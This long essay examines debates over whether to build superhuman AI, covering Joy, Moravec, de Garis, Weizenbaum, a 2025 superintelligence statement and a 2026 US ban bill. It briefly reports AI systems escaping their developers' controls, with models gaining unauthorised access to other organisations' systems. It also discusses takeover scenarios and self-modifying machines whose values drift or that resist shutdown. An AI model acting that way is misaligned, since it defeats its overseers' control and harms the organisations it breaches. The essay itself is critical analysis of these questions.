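People may have practical reasons to buy each machine, but nobody chooses the takeover that could result. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article in *Wired*, the computer scientist Bill Joy pointed out that a series of small, sensible advances can add up to great danger. Suppose that a billion people each buy a robot worth $1,000 to them, and that each purchase adds one chance in ten billion that machines will kill everyone. A buyer who thinks only of himself has little reason to worry, since even if he values his life at $10 million, the added risk to him is equivalent to losing a tenth of a cent. But the risk falls on eight billion people,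 so each purchase causes an average of 0.8 deaths, nearly all of them other people's. A billion such purchases add up to a 10% chance that everyone dies, which nobody would accept for a benefit worth $1,000.

The figures are invented, but they show how a billion reasonable purchases can produce an outcome that hardly any of the buyers would agree to. Children and people who never bought a robot would face the same risk. In Moravec's own scenario, no customer takes the decisive step, because the dangerous robots are those that a bankrupt company leaves behind in space.

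Later choices would also be less free than earlier ones. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and says he was disturbed to find it persuasive. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized from them. Eventually the decisions would become too complicated for people to make, and switching the machines off would "amount to suicide". Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, had described nearly the same process without alarm. He wrote that the machines would make more decisions for themselves, slowly develop purposes of their own, and become indispensable. By then society could no longer give up the robots, even though individual customers might still be free to change brands.

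A defender of Moravec can fairly point out that nobody voted for cars either. Cars changed every city on Earth through separate purchases, and we don't usually call that tyranny. But people who dislike what cars have done can still tax them, close streets to them and complain about them, and some cities have changed course. Weak consent at the start may be enough when people can change their minds later. Replacement needs much better consent than people give by buying things, because it leaves nobody to change their mind.

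Getting used to something is poor evidence that it is good. Danny Hillis gave Joy the same reassurance over dinner, saying that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. But he was talking about people merging with robots, who would still be there to adjust, unlike people who had been replaced.

### Asteroids and the Sun

Machines have their clearest advantage in space. They do not need air, and radiation and weightlessness affect them much less than they affect people. Moravec pointed out that the Apollo missions to the Moon cost forty times as much as the Viking project, which sent robot landers to Mars for a billion dollars. The landers operated for years, and he thought that with human abilities they would have discovered far more than the Apollo astronauts did. These are good reasons to send machines to Mars, but the Viking landers worked for people on Earth,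 and more capable ones could do the same.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec himself described a future in which machines take the rest of the universe and leave the Earth as "a nature preserve subsidized from space". Industry moves out to the greater resources of the solar system, and "meek humans would inherit the earth". If machines are so well suited to space, they have less reason to want the one planet that suits us, which makes coexistence easier to imagine. By 1995 Moravec expected the machines to come back for the Earth anyway, but he attributed this to competition among them, which would be odd to count as a practical benefit.

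His argument from catastrophe rests on a piece of mathematics. He claimed in 1978 that since bigger disasters happen less often, a civilisation that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever". Suppose that every century brings a 10% risk of extinction. The chance of lasting n centuries is then 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 1% within 4,400 years and keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose that expansion halves the risk each century, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The chance of surviving all of them is

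0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

So a civilisation that keeps cutting its risks quickly enough may last indefinitely, while one that stands still will not.

Moravec is right about that, but his argument counts against giving up progress forever, which few people propose. It gives little reason not to wait. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been even one in a thousand per century, our chance of surviving this long would have been 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Taking an extra century to learn how to control superhuman machines would therefore probably add less than a one in a thousand risk of extinction from asteroids and other natural disasters. New man-made dangers could make waiting riskier, but the machines are one of those dangers. The Sun won't force us to leave for about five billion years, according to Joy.

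The argument also works only if uploads or mind children count as us. Moravec told Platt that we could survive such catastrophes "by changing ourselves in the most fundamental way", but if the survivors are not us, replacement would itself end humanity. Machines under human direction could watch for asteroids, deflect them and design vaccines without replacing us.

Joy had a different objection to leaving the Earth to escape dangerous technology. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be most of us, and whether our problems might follow us to the stars. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile machine could strike the Earth and then travel to Mars. The halving of risk in the calculation above depends on settlements being separate enough that one disaster cannot reach them all.

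### Retirement from birth

Moravec expected that by about 2040 robots would be able to do every job at least as well as people. Platt asked how an economy could flourish if nobody earned money. Moravec replied that retired people already live on wealth that industry creates. He argued that people could retire earlier as industry grew more efficient, and at birth once it was fully automated. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay everyone social security for life.

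Nilsson had hoped for something similar in 1984, and it has attractions as a plan for living with machines. But it is a strange reason for accepting replacement, since people have to exist to draw their pensions and keep enough power to collect the tax. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a report on Moravec's book *Robot*, says that people would own these companies "only nominally", and that Moravec thought humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets. People in that position might live comfortably, but they would not control the tax that supports them.

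Platt asked what would happen if the companies looked for loopholes, as human businesses do. Moravec proposed antitrust rules, and police provisions under which honest companies would suppress rogue ones. Platt said the system still seemed unstable, and Moravec agreed. Compound growth illustrates the difficulty. If an honest company grows by 5% a year after tax and a cheat grows by 10%, the cheat will be about ten times as large after fifty years, and the honest companies will have trouble suppressing it.

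*Robot* is gloomier. In an excerpt that Joy reprints, Moravec compares humans with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better competitors arrived from the north. In a completely free market, he says, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Taxes and other government coercion could support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". On this account, the wealth lasts only as long as people stop the machines from competing freely. The promise of wealth is therefore a reason to keep control of the machines, or to develop them slowly until we know how to keep control.

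Moravec told Platt that designing the machines and the laws that govern them would be the most important thing humanity ever did. That belief is inconsistent with regarding humans as mosquitoes.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy called for a halt even though he had co-founded Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had spent 25 years making computers more powerful. He had also struggled throughout those years to make software reliable, and he thought people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot that builds robots can quickly get out of control. Small groups could also cause enormous harm, because the new technologies might require only knowledge, whereas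 nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities.

Joy considered defences and rejected them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system of tiny machines to protect living things from runaway replicators, but Joy replied that it might attack living things itself. He thought shields against the other technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

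Joy and Fredkin both feared the lone inventor, and both saw that the defence might be as bad as the threat. Fredkin concluded that decent people should build the technology carefully, while Joy concluded that they should not build it. Which of them is right depends on whether it is easier to stop everyone from building superhuman machines or to build one that stays under control, and neither showed that his own course was easier.

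Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that relinquishment can work. The United States unilaterally stopped developing them because they would take great effort to create, but other countries and terrorists could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and a similar treaty on chemical weapons in 1993. This precedent shows that a great power will sometimes give up a weapon while it has rivals, but it gives less assurance that the rivals will do the same. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards, partly because the treaty's lack of inspections allowed it to. Giving up superhuman machines would also mean giving up a fortune, whereas biological weapons had no customers.

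Joy knew that commerce would make it harder to check that people had given something up. He wrote that such checks get harder as the forbidden activity becomes more difficult to tell from the permitted one. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, with new protection for trade secrets so that companies could tolerate them. He also wanted scientists to take an oath, refuse dangerous work, and report it even at great personal sacrifice.

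Joy also described how Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues failed to stop work on the atomic bomb, which they had begun because Hitler might get one. When Germany surrendered, some of them thought they should stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing. Joy suspected that the real reason was momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. This should worry anyone who justifies a race by pointing to a rival, because the work continued after the rival was defeated. Joy's critics could fairly answer that the case also shows how rarely people stop.

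*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment "unrealistic" and complained that he had not read the earlier literature. That complaint has some merit, but it does not refute his argument. Joy renewed his call for limits that October at a Carnegie Mellon conference, described in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000). Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's Robotics Institute, thought limits unnecessary because he did not expect society to invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities. He was badly wrong about the billions, but he assumed that society could decide whether to spend them. So did the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who told the conference that our task is to make the future rather than predict it.

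### Attempts at a ban in 2025 and 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures but no legal force.

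The statement's second condition requires the public to agree to the outcome, which is nearly the opposite of Moravec's view that people consent by accepting each product along the way. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' polling found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because organisations that commission polls tend to get results that favour their position. But many of that 64% presumably use chatbots, and if Moravec counted their subscriptions as votes for superintelligence, he would misread their views.

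On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sought a legally enforceable ban by unveiling the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

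Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to AI systems that had escaped their developers' controls. After the OpenAI break-out in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company. None of these systems is described as resisting shutdown, so the incidents fall well short of what Fredkin feared, but they make it harder to assume that a laboratory will always know what its machine is doing in time to switch it off.

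Some people in the industry also want the ban. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But according to the article, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump has resisted broad federal oversight. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, his administration's main step on access to new models was a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share them with the government before release. The bill had not become law by early December and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

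Drafting the bill runs into the difficulty that Joy described. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is broader than the 2025 statement, which was aimed at machines that significantly outperform all humans at essentially everything. A court might well find that the bill's wording covers AI systems already on sale. A narrower definition would exclude them, but inspectors would then have to tell a forbidden system from a permitted one that was nearly as capable and ran on the same computers.

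The bill addresses Moravec's argument that a country that stops alone will lose to its rivals. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Whether China would agree is unknown, and an American law could not force it to. Still, a bill's failure in its first months is weak evidence that nobody can stop the machines, because most bills fail and many laws passed only after several attempts. Fredkin thought a ban would have to cover everyone who uses electricity. As long as the most advanced systems need enormous data centres, it would have to cover only the people who run those centres, though enforcing it will get harder if computing keeps getting cheaper.

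## Why did Hugo de Garis expect the question to divide humanity?

Fredkin thought nobody could stop people from building superhuman machines, and Joy hoped to persuade everyone to stop. Hugo de Garis came to expect a war over whether to build them. An Australian trained in theoretical physics, he went back to university at forty to take a doctorate in AI in Brussels, where he set out the problem in two papers.

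In the first, *What If AI Succeeds?* (*AI Magazine*, 1989), de Garis predicted that within a generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. World politics might then center on who or what should be the dominant species on the planet, and he called for a world conference to discuss it. The contents page of that issue, *Vol. 10 No. 2*, also lists an article on how far expert systems could go and a column about the chess machine Deep Thought, so the conference probably didn't seem urgent to most readers.

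He gave his reasons more fully in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which he wrote in May 1989. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine far more intelligent than people.

### The machine that redesigns itself

De Garis accepted that people would build machines that were fairly intelligent and completely obedient. He worried about a machine clever enough to redesign itself, which he called a "Darwinian artilect". It would try changes on parts of itself and keep the ones that worked, as natural selection does, but at electronic speed.

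His argument concerns how a machine can tell whether a change to itself is an improvement. If it changes how it stores memories, it can check whether it now plans better, and if it changes how it plans, it can check whether it achieves more of its goals. But the structures at the top of its design provide the standards for judging everything below them. When the machine alters those structures, it has no higher standard for judging the result. Living things are in the same position, and their only test is survival. De Garis thought it "just possible" that artilects would have no alternative to the same test.

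In that case the rules people built in might not last. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. De Garis thought such laws unsuitable for machines that make random changes to themselves. Their "moral circuits" might change until they felt no sympathy for people, and if materials ran short they might decide to remove the inferior species that used the most. He pointed out that we kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms. People could not predict these changes, because they are not intelligent enough to understand them.

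The step about survival is not justified, because a machine can judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has. A father offered a pill that would make him happier but indifferent to his children will refuse it because he cares about them now, and he needs no higher standard. Similarly, a machine that wanted people to flourish would have good reason to reject a new version of itself that did not.

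But the father knows what the pill does, while a machine experimenting on a design with billions of parts may not know what its changes do. The older version may understand the newer one only about as well as we would if each version is much cleverer than the last. If each redesign has a 99% chance of leaving the machine's concern for people intact, the chance that it is still intact after 100 redesigns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and after 500 it is below 1%. De Garis therefore makes a poor case that artilects would care only about survival, but he makes a fairly good case that nobody could be sure what they would care about, which is all the rest of his argument needs.

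He also noticed that the artilects would have a similar problem. A failed experiment might be an immortal being that objected to its makers switching it off. The artilects could experiment less and stagnate, accept death as animals do, or spread into space to find room for everyone.

### Physicists and soldier robots

De Garis compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He wrote that very few of those physicists thought hard about life in a world with nuclear weapons when they learned that the uranium atom could split. He wanted his own colleagues to consider the consequences of their work earlier, and thought they had more reason to, since a bomb has the great advantage of being "totally stupid" and does nothing until people use it.

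The history is less encouraging than he suggests, because thinking early was not enough. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger at once, and early in 1939 he asked colleagues abroad to keep their results on chain reactions secret. A rival team in Paris published anyway. Szilard then helped start the American bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

De Garis expected the same fear to defeat a ban on artilects. In 1989 he thought they might arrive in 20 to 50 years, before any world state existed to enforce one. Each military power would argue that it could not risk stopping in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots". He therefore wanted at least a "skeleton world government" within a generation, and hoped that better telecommunications and a common language would make one possible. No such government has formed, although telecommunications have improved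 and a common language has largely emerged.

### Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis also asked whether a ban, even if it held, should last forever. He wrote that one could argue humanity has a moral duty to begin the next major phase in evolution, and that failing to do so would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. He called the people who would agree Cosmists, because he expected artilects to leave Earth for the stars. He called their opponents Terras, and later Terrans, because they wanted humans to remain dominant on Earth.

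De Garis (2001) gave each side a chapter in *The Artilect War*, a later book draft. In his view, the best Cosmist argument is the "big picture". People live for about 80 years on one planet of one star among 200 billion in the galaxy, so on the cosmic scale they have "zero significance". An artilect the size of an asteroid could live indefinitely, travel, and discover things we could not understand.

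This argument would also make the artilect insignificant, because an asteroid is negligible compared with a galaxy. If artilects matter because of what they can think and feel, then people matter for the same reason, whatever their size.

He also told a story in which a powerful alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into larger creatures. Plants, animals and people never appear, and Beethoven's Ninth is never written. De Garis thinks we would call this a tragedy, although larger creatures have eaten a great many bacteria, and he asks what the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth would be. But bacteria don't mind being eaten, and they have no plans or families. The story would be a better test if the alien found a planet of people and had to decide whether to let something kill them all for the sake of music they would never hear.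 De Garis also says that we are too dumb to know what the artilects' masterpieces would be, which makes it hard for him to be confident that they would justify human extinction.

The Terrans put human survival first. They argue that artilects might come to see people as pests, that nobody can calculate the risk, and that the only way to eliminate it is never to build them. Zero risk is a strict standard, since hardly anything we do is free of risk, but the less anyone knows about a danger to everyone, the more reason there is to be careful.

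De Garis adds that Terrans would fear artilects simply for being different, and that this fear would count even if it had no good basis, because billions of people would suffer from it. That is a bad argument, because it would also allow a majority to drive out any minority that frightened it.

The Terrans' best argument is that the Cosmists would be risking other people's lives. De Garis thought people might have to build artilects for the same reason Edmund Hillary had to climb Everest, because the challenge was there. But Hillary risked only his own life and the lives of companions who had agreed to go. His curiosity would not have justified the climb if it had endangered everyone in Asia.

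De Garis admits that the names favour one side. He chose "Terran" to suggest people who look inward, and said he did so because he was a Cosmist.

### Sending the Cosmists away

In 1990 de Garis saw one possible way to avoid the conflict. Twenty-first-century spacecraft might carry whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences. This would answer the complaint that Cosmists were gambling with other people's lives, as long as the artilects stayed there.

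De Garis himself objected that the artilects could return to Earth and, with their superior intellects, easily defeat any defences the Terrans had prepared. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noticed the resemblance to Moravec, who thought that machines in space would leave the Earth alone only for a time. Distance might not delay the artilects for long, because they would presumably build better ships than the ones that had carried their makers.

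The plan would also fail if anyone built artilects on Earth, so the Terrans would need to enforce the ban that de Garis thought impossible without a world government. The Cosmists would have little reason to leave while Earth had all the best laboratories and factories. Still, emigration might be useful as part of a treaty, since people who expect to get some of what they want have less reason to fight.

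### Cyborgs

Another compromise would be for people to become artilects themselves by adding artificial parts to their brains. Minsky recommended something like this in 1994, when he said that the machines would be our children. In 2001 de Garis called this compromise naive, because it would avoid the conflict only if everyone changed at the same rate.

He also doubted that the result would still be a person. He estimated that a grain of sugar could in principle hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a human brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, the child would use only about a trillionth of its capacity for human thoughts, and he concluded that she would in effect have killed her baby. But computing capacity is a poor measure of who somebody is. The child might use the grain as people use a library, and remain the same person. If the grain produced most of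 the child's desires and decisions, however, his conclusion would be hard to reject.

By 2008, when he presented a conference paper also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis counted the Cyborgs as a third camp. He still did not think they would prevent a war. He expected Terrans to see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and to be more alarmed when they could not tell by looking who was still human. He later seems to have warmed to the idea of merging with machines. In an interview that Lifeboat Foundation's *Hugo de Garis* describes, he advises people who want to stay relevant to do so.

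### The forecast war

In 1990 de Garis wrote that he could envisage a bitter conflict on a "planetary and military scale". His forecast then became more certain, and a post titled *Artilects & stuff* quotes him as saying that a war killing billions would be "almost inevitable" before the end of the twenty-first century. The 2008 paper uses both "will kill" and "may lead to", but in *The Artilect Debate*, De Garis and Halioris (2009) wrote only that the issue had "the potential to cause conflict on a global scale".

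De Garis describes how the war would start. Household robots get cleverer every year until their owners become alarmed. Political parties form, and then people begin to assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans know they must act before the artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose. They seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have been following the Terrans' arguments, so they are already armed.

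The pressure to strike first is the most plausible part of de Garis's forecast, because a side that expects to be helpless later has a reason to fight now. But the Terrans' calculation is flawed. De Garis says they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than lose billions of people, and with those figures even a one in a thousand risk of extinction might seem to justify the strike. Yet he also forecasts that the strike would start a war that kills billions. Suppose that eight billion people are alive, and that the war kills half of them but prevents the artilects from being built. If we count only those people, the strike saves lives on average only if the artilects would have been more than 50% likely to kill everyone. A Terran who also counted future generations would accept a lower probability, but anyone who believed de Garis would have a strong reason to try almost anything else first.

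World government poses another difficulty for his prediction. In 1990 he argued that a ban would fail because no world government would exist in time. In 2008 he expected one by mid-century, before the war. A government strong enough to be worth seizing might also be able to enforce a ban, in which case the Terrans would not need to kill anyone.

De Garis reached his figure of billions by extending a graph of deaths in major wars to the late twenty-first century. The graph shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. If deaths rose from 1 million around 1810 to 75 million around 1943 and kept growing at the same rate, a major war in 2090 would kill about 9 billion people, more than are alive today.

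Three wars are very little evidence for a trend, though, and the choice of wars matters. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people in the mid-nineteenth century, and including it would make the rise much less smooth. The graph also concerns only how deadly a major war would be. It gives no reason to expect one or to think it would be about artilects. Nuclear weapons already make a war with billions of deaths possible, and governments have so far avoided one.

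Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew de Garis a little, was not convinced either. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, he doubted there would be another world war, and thought that if there were, it would be about religion, money and national pride. But he called the dilemma "real and inescapable", and expected it to get mixed up with more familiar quarrels.

### A divided man and his audiences

Goertzel called de Garis a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" because he built artificial brains for a living while warning that they might destroy the world. His CAM-Brain Machine evolved small neural networks by trial and error, and he hoped to use it to run a robot kitten with a billion artificial neurons. He therefore had experience building things by a process whose results he could not predict, which may explain why he took the Darwinian artilect so seriously.

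De Garis admitted that he was torn himself, writing "Publicly I'm Terran" and "privately I'm Cosmist". The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. Yet he thought that never building them would be an even greater tragedy. He defended continuing his own work by arguing that AI near the human level was decades away and that useful robots would come first. He said people should use the time to debate and be ready to decide when the machines threatened to overtake them.

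De Garis thought most people were equally torn, based on votes he held after his talks. In the 2008 paper, he says he asked whether humanity should build artilects even though advanced ones might choose to exterminate us. He had expected about 10% to vote Cosmist and 90% Terran, but the results were usually around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60.

De Garis at first suspected that people new to the question were voting at random. He changed his talks to emphasize the horrors of the war and the strength of the Terran case, but the vote stayed near the middle, and he gradually concluded that it showed a real division within each person. But random voting would also produce a vote that stayed near the middle when the arguments changed. If 100 people each tossed a coin, the result would fall between 40/60 and 60/40 about 96% of the time. De Garis gives no audience sizes, dates or individual counts, so nobody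 can tell whether his results varied more or less than coin tosses would. His audiences were also not a representative sample of humanity, because they had chosen to attend a talk about building godlike machines.

Even if de Garis was right about his audiences, it is odd that he found the result so gloomy. He thought an even split would make the war more bitter, but people who feel strongly both ways are not usually keen to fight, and they are the natural supporters of a compromise.

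### How well does it fit 2026?

De Garis was right that the question would enter politics, though it took longer than he hoped. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he was advising on a Hollywood film about it and believed the issue should be mainstream by 2014. The closest event to his world conference came in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England. A bill to ban superintelligence reached the US Congress in 2026.

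Several of his predictions from 2001 look accurate. He expected talking computers that would learn their owners' interests and keep lonely people company. He thought that rivalry between the United States and China would be the main argument against stopping, and that the heads of AI companies would try to make their products seem "warm and fuzzy". His divided position has also become common in the industry. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they continued to develop AI afterward.

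De Garis was wrong about how the machines would be developed. He thought researchers would first need molecular robots to find out how the brain works, but language models learned from text while the brain remained largely mysterious. He also expected military research to be the hardest to stop, whereas private companies now build the most capable systems.

The two camps fit today's debate less well. A Cosmist, in de Garis's sense, knowingly accepts the risk of human extinction for the sake of the artilects. Most people who want to build superhuman machines today hope for cures, profits or an advantage over China, and think they can keep the risk small. They and their opponents therefore disagree about facts as well as values, and evidence could change some minds. Many of those opponents are not strict Terrans either. The 2025 statement against superintelligence would allow it to be built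 later. The organisers' poll also found a large majority for the statement, not an even split, although it asked a different question from de Garis's.

De Garis insisted that the choice was binary, since people either build artilects or they don't. But they can also build them later, or build weaker machines and stop there for a while. His own plan in 2001 was to continue for some decades and then decide. That plan is dangerous because it needs a body with the power to stop the work when the time comes, and in 2026 none exists.

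## Why did Joseph Weizenbaum and other critics reject the idea?

De Garis wanted to keep building and let people decide later whether to stop. Joseph Weizenbaum thought scientists should refuse to start some kinds of work, even work that would succeed. Weizenbaum, who came from a Jewish family, fled Germany for the United States in 1936 and taught computer science at MIT from 1963 to 1988. His best-known program, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. It understood nothing, yet some users became deeply involved with it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby hoped that programs like it could treat patients.

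Weizenbaum was dismayed, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes it as a book about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Moravec had barely begun to make his case by then, but Weizenbaum later attacked him on the same principles.

### Calculation and judgement

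The book's subtitle is *From Judgment to Calculation*. Calculation means getting from given premises to an answer by following rules, which a computer can do. Judgement means choosing based on what one values, and Weizenbaum thought people learn what to value by living a human life. For example, a computer might work out which of two treatments would let a dying woman live longer, but deciding whether she should prefer fewer weeks at home takes judgement.

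Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, quoted his own book, which says he saw "no way to put a bound" on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that its intelligence would always be "alien" to some human affairs, because people learn about the world by having bodies and growing up among other people, and a computer would have to learn in some other way.

Weizenbaum gave an example years later in an interview with the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, published in English as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. A young man who has quarrelled with his girlfriend is sitting sadly in a library, and a criminal on the run is sitting in a station waiting room. Each feels a hand on his shoulder. Nobody can say what the touch means to either man without knowing his story. He added that every person is the result of an individual history, so even a robot that looked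 and moved exactly like a human being would never be one.

That last point is true, but it doesn't trouble Moravec, who wanted successors that were better than human beings. A different history also doesn't always prevent understanding, since historians understand a good deal about the Romans. John McCarthy gave a stronger counterexample in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), where he pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind have had very different experiences from the rest of us, yet those who overcome their handicaps arrive at surprisingly similar views of the world.

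But deaf-blind people have bodies and families. Helen Keller learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Her case shows that a person can learn language without sight or hearing, which Weizenbaum could accept.

Language models are a harder test of Weizenbaum's argument because they learned from text, without having bodies, and can still explain both of his scenes. He was wrong if he meant that a machine could not work out what the touch on the shoulder signified. He may still be right if he meant that it would not know what being touched is like, but that is a claim about consciousness.

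Weizenbaum's conclusion about what computers ought to do rests on a weaker claim than this. He compared computer therapy to lobotomy, a brain operation that "cures" some mental disorders but does terrible harm. He wrote that surgeons have to treat a patient partly as an object while they operate, but that the patient must never come to see himself that way. He feared that computer therapy would teach patients to see themselves as objects, whether or not their symptoms improved.

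McCarthy replied that lobotomy doesn't cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. This matters in practice because, if the harm is a side effect, doctors can test for it before they allow the treatment, as they do with drugs. McCarthy thought that work on a computer therapist was premature anyway. Testing is a sensible answer to the worry about patients, but it would not detect the harm to the wider culture that Weizenbaum also predicted, since people who never used the program might come to think less of themselves because it existed. However, anyone could claim that something new does harm that no test can detect.

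### McCarthy's "unreasonable book"

McCarthy called his published review *An Unreasonable Book*. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and contradicted them later, so that it was hard to tell what he believed. A later draft found five main points in the book:

1. Computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans.
2. There are tasks that computers should not do.
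3. Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and of life.
4. Science is not the only source of knowledge, or even the main one.
5. Certain people and institutions are bad.

For the reasons above, Weizenbaum rejected the point about reasoning power, but he accepted the one about tasks. He said that science impoverishes people's view of life only when they treat it as the sole legitimate view, and he thought the same of religion and political dogma. He said this was the closest the book came to a main point.

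Weizenbaum asked McCarthy how he knew that his children were his own, and whether science had told him. McCarthy admitted that the question had exposed a misstatement. He revised his claim to say that science was the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, but said he wasn't satisfied with that either. McCarthy also thought Weizenbaum was blaming logic for other people's bad premises. If the Defense Department feeds false assumptions into a computer and gets a foolish answer, he argued, the fault lies in the assumptions.

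The argument about bad people was mostly political. McCarthy had linked the book to the New Left, but he agreed to drop the sentence unless he could word it better. Weizenbaum said he would call very few people bad, giving Hitler and Himmler as examples, but that some of his colleagues held dangerous views and spoke irresponsibly to the public.

McCarthy's strongest objection was to the word "obscene", which Weizenbaum had applied to some research. McCarthy asked for a definition and wondered how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not doing obscene work. He feared that officials or activists would use such a vague term to gain power over scientists. Weizenbaum had written that people who understand themselves "do not need to ask what they should do", and he insisted this meant that people need no experts to tell them right from wrong. But confident people have done dreadful things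 without asking anyone. When two thoughtful scientists disagree about whether a project is obscene, as these two did, somebody has to settle the matter, and Weizenbaum gave no rule for doing so.

Still, a rule can clearly apply to some cases even if others are hard to judge. Nobody has an exact definition of cruelty, but we rightly forbid cruel experiments on people. McCarthy's objection is a good reason to write the rules carefully, but it doesn't show that every project is permissible.

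The historian Philipp Sarasin partly agrees with McCarthy about the style of Weizenbaum's book. Rereading it more than forty years after its German publication, Sarasin (2022) found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory. McCarthy never thought he had lost the argument, and in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) he wrote that he had already dealt with such views "at more than sufficient length".

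### Was Weizenbaum alone?

Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, shows that some AI researchers did consider the social effects of their work, contrary to the usual story of a lone heretic denouncing a profession that had never thought about them. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all from machine intelligence research or related industries, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss these effects. Donald Michie organised the meeting and tried out his survey on machine takeover there. The participants worried that people would hand over decisions to machines and lose control of systems too complex to understand, and that international competition would be cut-throat. They also feared that the technology would help "political megalomaniacs". McCarthy attended as an expert speaker, although one history of the field says he refused to come.

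Michie's reading for the meeting included a paper by Weizenbaum on how computers would change people's image of themselves, so the researchers had heard the criticism four years before the book. But they put off acting on it until the machines were more capable, and McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to fears about funding. That may be too harsh, because a person can list the dangers of a technology and honestly believe that nobody yet knows enough to act. Still, the researchers would have been more convincing if they had said when it would no longer be too early.

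Not all of Weizenbaum's colleagues dismissed him in 1976. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory told McCarthy that his review of the book was very well done, but in the same message he sent *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), notes on the good points that he thought Weizenbaum had often made poorly. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) was also divided, calling the book a mosaic of careful analysis and passionate pleading. Weizenbaum had allies outside AI too, such as the historian Lewis Mumford, and he later helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Unlike the men at Lake Como, Weizenbaum thought some projects were already wrong, however far off success might be.

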